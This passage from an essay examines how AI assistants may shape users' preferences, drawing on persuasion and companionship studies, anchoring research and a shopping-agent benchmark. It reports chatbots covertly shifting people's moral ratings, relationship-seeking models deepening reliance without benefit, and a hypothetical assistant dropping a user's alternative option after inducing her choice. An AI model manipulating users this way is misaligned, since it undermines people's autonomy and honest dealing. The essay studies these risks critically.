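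The effects of deliberate persuasion lasted longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion. The study is small, and the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, as extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this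 explanation out.

Longer use can change whom people want to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who said they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Among people assigned to discuss personal topics, the share for AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent and the share for humans fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Neither changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. Participants only stated their preferences, and nobody checked whom they later turned to.

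Some of this change may be learning. In the same paper's shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes found it more supportive than they had expected, including those who had asked for a human. They may have discovered that they liked it, as Alice might discover that she likes the mountains.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) fits that explanation less well. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal workings to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions made people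 sadder to end the conversations and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, with no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. An assistant that judged an option by how much people sought it would have rated it more highly over time, even as they enjoyed it less.

### Whether open options limit the damage

One reply is that such influence makes it more important to keep options open. If the assistant has talked Alice into going to the sea but still holds a reservation at the mountain hotel, she can change her mind when the influence wears off.

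Suppose the effect of the steering on the user wears off before the deadline with probability f. Judged by what she would have wanted without steering, having only the seaside hotel is worth 5 to her, and having both hotels is worth 5 + 5f before the cost of keeping both. If that cost is 2, keeping both is worthwhile when f is above 0.4.

The experiments suggest that f varies widely. It would be high for an influence like the one Rahman and colleagues measured, so a short break between a conversation and an irreversible booking could protect Alice with almost no downside. She would benefit from waiting even if she learned nothing, because the assistant's influence would fade. Two weeks would not be long enough for an influence like the one Teng and colleagues measured to fade.

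When f is 0, the mountain hotel adds nothing. Alice has both reservations, freely picks the sea, and would say that she had a real choice. The people in the study by Shi and colleagues were in a similar position. The study didn't take away their friends, and the survey let them choose both an AI and a human, but fewer of them chose a human at the end. Someone who checked only which options they still had would have found nothing wrong.

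The safeguard also depends on who decides what to keep. An assistant that judges by Alice's later wishes, and knows that it has made her want the sea, will see the mountain hotel as a waste of 2 and release it. It would hold both rooms only if its designers had told it to count what she would have wanted without its influence, or had forbidden it to release a room without asking her. Even then, she would probably tell it to release the mountain hotel.

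## How settled people's preferences are

An assistant can more easily talk Alice into choosing the sea if she has no firm view about it. Which reason for keeping options open matters most in practice depends on how many people have no firm view, how many already know what they want, and how many will find out. The experiments show which questions people can answer and which they struggle with, but they don't give the percentage of people in each of these groups.

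### Discovered or constructed

People often choose inconsistently in experiments, and economists who believe in settled preferences have had to explain why. Charles Plott's explanation, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), is the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task, and that with enough practice and enough at stake, their choices come to reflect those preferences.

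Psychologists and consumer researchers such as Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and James Bettman hold that people often construct a preference when they need one, and that the result depends on the question and the setting. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe this view and the view that people already have stable preferences as opposite poles. They place most researchers in between, as holding that people construct preferences when they are new to something. Alice might then construct a taste for walking holidays on her first trip and consult it before her tenth.

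If people discover their preferences, those who start with different impressions should have similar preferences on average once they have enough experience. If people construct their preferences, their first impressions should continue to affect what they prefer even after that experience.

Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls working with colleagues in the late 1990s and early 2000s to test Plott's hypothesis that practice makes people consistent. Even after repeated practice with real incentives, people often went on violating expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but these people may still have had preferences to discover, since someone can have a steady preference that breaks the theory's rules.

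The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also rejected Plott's hypothesis, but thought that people sometimes recognise one of their conflicting answers as closer to what they really want. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he gave the example of someone who has lost either a theatre ticket or its price in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they wouldn't buy another, then changed their minds when they considered the lost cash. People who considered the losses in the opposite order kept to their decision to buy. If people had only wanted to seem consistent, both groups would have kept to their first answer.

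Kahneman contrasted this with a choice between two public health programmes, which people make differently depending on whether the description mentions lives saved or lives lost. When people saw that their answers conflicted, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them. The ticket example looks like self-uncertainty because people found an answer they were willing to stand by, whereas they seem to have had no answer to the health question. Kahneman's observations were informal, and Sugden doubts that people have a stable "true self" to consult, since their view of which answer is truer may also depend on the context.

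### Arbitrary prices and orderly choices

Striking evidence that people construct their preferences comes from experiments in which an irrelevant number changed what people would pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that their answers could lead to a real purchase.

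The 20 per cent of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the 20 per cent with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

To address the objection that the students had never used the keyboard, Ariely and colleagues ran an experiment with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which people could hear in full before they priced it. First, 132 people listened to a high-pitched tone for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they all stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had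 started with 50 cents asked for 60. The gap didn't narrow with experience, although people sensibly wanted more money for longer noises.

A market didn't remove the effect either. When Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against one another to hear the noise for the lowest payment, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started with 10 cents didn't converge with groups that had started with a dollar. Participants earned an average of 8 cents per noise in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Experience made people consistent with others in their group and with their own earlier answers.

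Another experiment found a limit to the effect. The researchers made the noises and payments ten times larger and again used social security numbers as the starting figures. People with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and people with low numbers for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, the numbers made no detectable difference to the ranking.

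If the same holds for Alice, her rankings will be more reliable than the amounts she assigns to her options. That is a problem for an assistant, because the hotel calculation needs amounts. Suppose an irrelevant number shifted her whole range up by 10, a tenth of its width, to between −30 and 70. Booking now would then be worth 25 and holding the reservation 24.5, so the assistant would book instead of holding.

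People may not even know whether they would like something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports studies in which some people had no existing sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. The off-switch game requires people to know at least that much, because the robot learns only whether they think its action would do them good or harm.

### Later tests of the anchoring results

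Other researchers have had mixed success replicating these findings. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate, but in the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones.

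A much larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results from research on anchoring, the influence of a starting number on a later judgement. On average, the judgements of people given a high number and people given a low one differed by 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect that persisted after extensive corrections for publication bias. But the review covers many kinds of judgement, not only what people would pay, and it reports weaker or no effects when the number is random or when people have money at stake.

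It seems to matter whether people know the number is meaningless. In a later experiment, 316 people each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for only about 5 per cent more than those with low rolls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A social security number is less obviously random as a price, and about a third of participants in one earlier study thought theirs was informative.

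These results weaken the claim that people's values are arbitrary. Someone who takes a number as a hint about what a bottle of wine usually costs is trying to learn something, even if the hint is bad. This explanation fits the results for the noise less well, because people had already heard the noise. But an offer of 50 cents might still have suggested a normal payment.

The wine drinkers' valuations also changed. After they traded bottles with one another, the typical distance between their asking prices and their group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. They may have learned something about the wine or adopted other people's opinions of it, and their prices alone can't show which.

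### Whether people foresee their own change

A person can have settled preferences today and different ones in ten years. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past decade or how much they would change in the next. People generally expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said they had changed over the last ten. If this is right, Alice will tend to undervalue options she keeps open only in case she changes.

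One criticism is that the comparison relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Another is that a person can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Alice now rates seaside holidays at 5 out of 10 and knows that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 7. If she has to predict a single rating, her best answer is 5. A researcher would record that she expected no change and later find a change of 2, although she had made no mistake.

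A smaller experiment in the same paper largely avoids this problem. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. People's liking for a favourite band can fall much further than it can rise, so anyone who foresaw this should have offered less for the future concert. The comparison is imperfect because some of the older bands may have been past their best.

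An assistant can allow for both problems by asking Alice how likely she is to change her mind, as well as what she expects to want. An option's value comes from how widely her future tastes might vary, which her single best guess doesn't show.

### Whether people pay for flexibility

People who are unsure of their future tastes should be willing to pay for a longer menu, as in Kreps's theorem. But Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024) report in *A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice* that the amount people pay is a poor measure of how unsure they are. In four online experiments, they asked 1,997 Americans to imagine choosing a health plan for the coming year. Participants knew they would need physiotherapy but not how much. In most of the experiments, it would be either 5 or 25 sessions.

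Each experiment had three stages:

- Participants chose between single clinics, knowing how many sessions they would need. Their choices showed how much they cared about quality and travelling time in each case.
- They chose between single clinics without knowing the number of sessions.
- They chose between plans that each covered three clinics, and would be able to pick a clinic after learning how many sessions they needed.

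The researchers used the first two stages to estimate what the flexibility in the third was worth to each person. Participants gave that flexibility between 3.9 and 8.1 times as much weight as their own tastes and the probabilities justified.

The multiple of 3.9 can't apply to every choice. When Alice was equally likely to want the mountains or the sea, keeping a second hotel available was worth 5 to her. If she valued flexibility at 3.9 times its worth, she would pay up to 19.5 for the second hotel, though even the right hotel was worth only 10. In the experiments, flexibility was worth little compared with the clinics themselves, and people may like having a choice for its own sake.

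Participants also handled the probabilities badly. When one of the two outcomes had a 10 per cent chance, they chose as if it had a 48 per cent chance. An assistant could help users by working out the odds. It should not treat a request for more options as proof that someone is very unsure.

The experiments are limited as evidence about settled preferences. The plans were imaginary, so nobody paid for the flexibility they chose, and participants were unsure about their health, not their tastes. Gorji and colleagues measured how people value the chance to respond to news, which is relevant to self-uncertainty, but not how often people are unsure what they like.

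### What shoppers can say when asked

In the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues, every participant needed help with at least one of the ten questions. Eleven of the 25 asked for both examples and explanations, and the other fourteen asked for only one. Apart from gender, no feature was easy for everyone or difficult for everyone, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of what to ask and what to explain.

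The success rates of 85 per cent for examples and 75 per cent for explanations could understate how much these helped, because the researchers counted "I don't care" as a settled preference when someone said it straight away but not when they said it after seeing examples. A shopper may well look at several necklines and decide that any will do.

The figures could also overstate the benefit, because any written answer counted as a preference. Nobody checked whether participants would give the same answer a week later or buy a sweater that matched it. The study also had no comparison group that answered each question again without help. Some people might have named a neckline the second time just because they were asked again.

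The participants were mostly young and joined by word of mouth, and only seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. People probably know more about what they want when they buy something for the tenth time. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, participants mostly repeated their survey answers two weeks later, which suggests many of their opinions were fairly settled. But repeated answers on familiar topics are little help in predicting how someone would choose a career or a first walking holiday.

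### Agents that have to teach as well as ask

Saracay and colleagues built these findings into COPREF, a model of a user who becomes aware of preferences during a conversation. It divides product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as size, as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples to form a preference about an "experience" feature, and they need an explanation, such as how two fabrics differ, to form one about a "credence" feature.

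They then used the model in COSHOP, a test of shopping agents that recommend clothes, films and books. It has 100 simulated users per product type, each based on a real customer's history. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features they have become aware of. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target, which is the last item the real customer bought or rated highly.

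Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to work with the simulated users. With those users, the highest success rate among the five models tested for any type of product was 56 per cent, which GPT-5.2 achieved for clothes. The best results for films and books were 46 and 20 per cent, both from GPT-4.1 mini. Companies have since released stronger models, so current assistants may do better.

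GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time on average with users who could answer any question it asked, but 27.7 per cent of the time with users who needed examples or explanations for some features. Asking is therefore not always enough to combine what the assistant and user know, because the user may need to learn something from the assistant before they can answer.

The agents did little of this teaching. They asked questions and showed products, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the user had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. A better description costs much less than a trial night at a hotel, so an assistant should try one before concluding that the user's preferences will become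 clear only with time.

COSHOP doesn't show how often real shoppers need this help, because its designers used past purchases to infer which features each simulated user could discuss. If a customer had bought black clothes about as often as the catalogue offered them, the simulated user needed to see examples before stating a preference about colour. A real customer with the same history might already know they wanted a black coat. The average simulated clothes shopper could state a preference on about 6 features when asked, but needed examples for 21 and explanations for 9.

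The model also fixes each user's target item in advance, so its "constructed" preferences are discovered ones in Plott's sense. Conversation can make a user aware of more features, but it can't change what they want or make them forget a preference. If an agent showed someone a green coat and they came to like it more than the black one they had planned to buy, COSHOP would count this as a failure.

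The sweater study can't separate the two either. A better test would show different people different examples first, then show everyone the full range, and check whether their final choices depended on what they had seen first. If the first examples made no difference, the shoppers probably discovered tastes they already had. If the choices did depend on them, the examples may have helped create those tastes, though some shoppers might have stopped looking once they found something they liked, as Alice did when she gave up on the mountains after one bad week.
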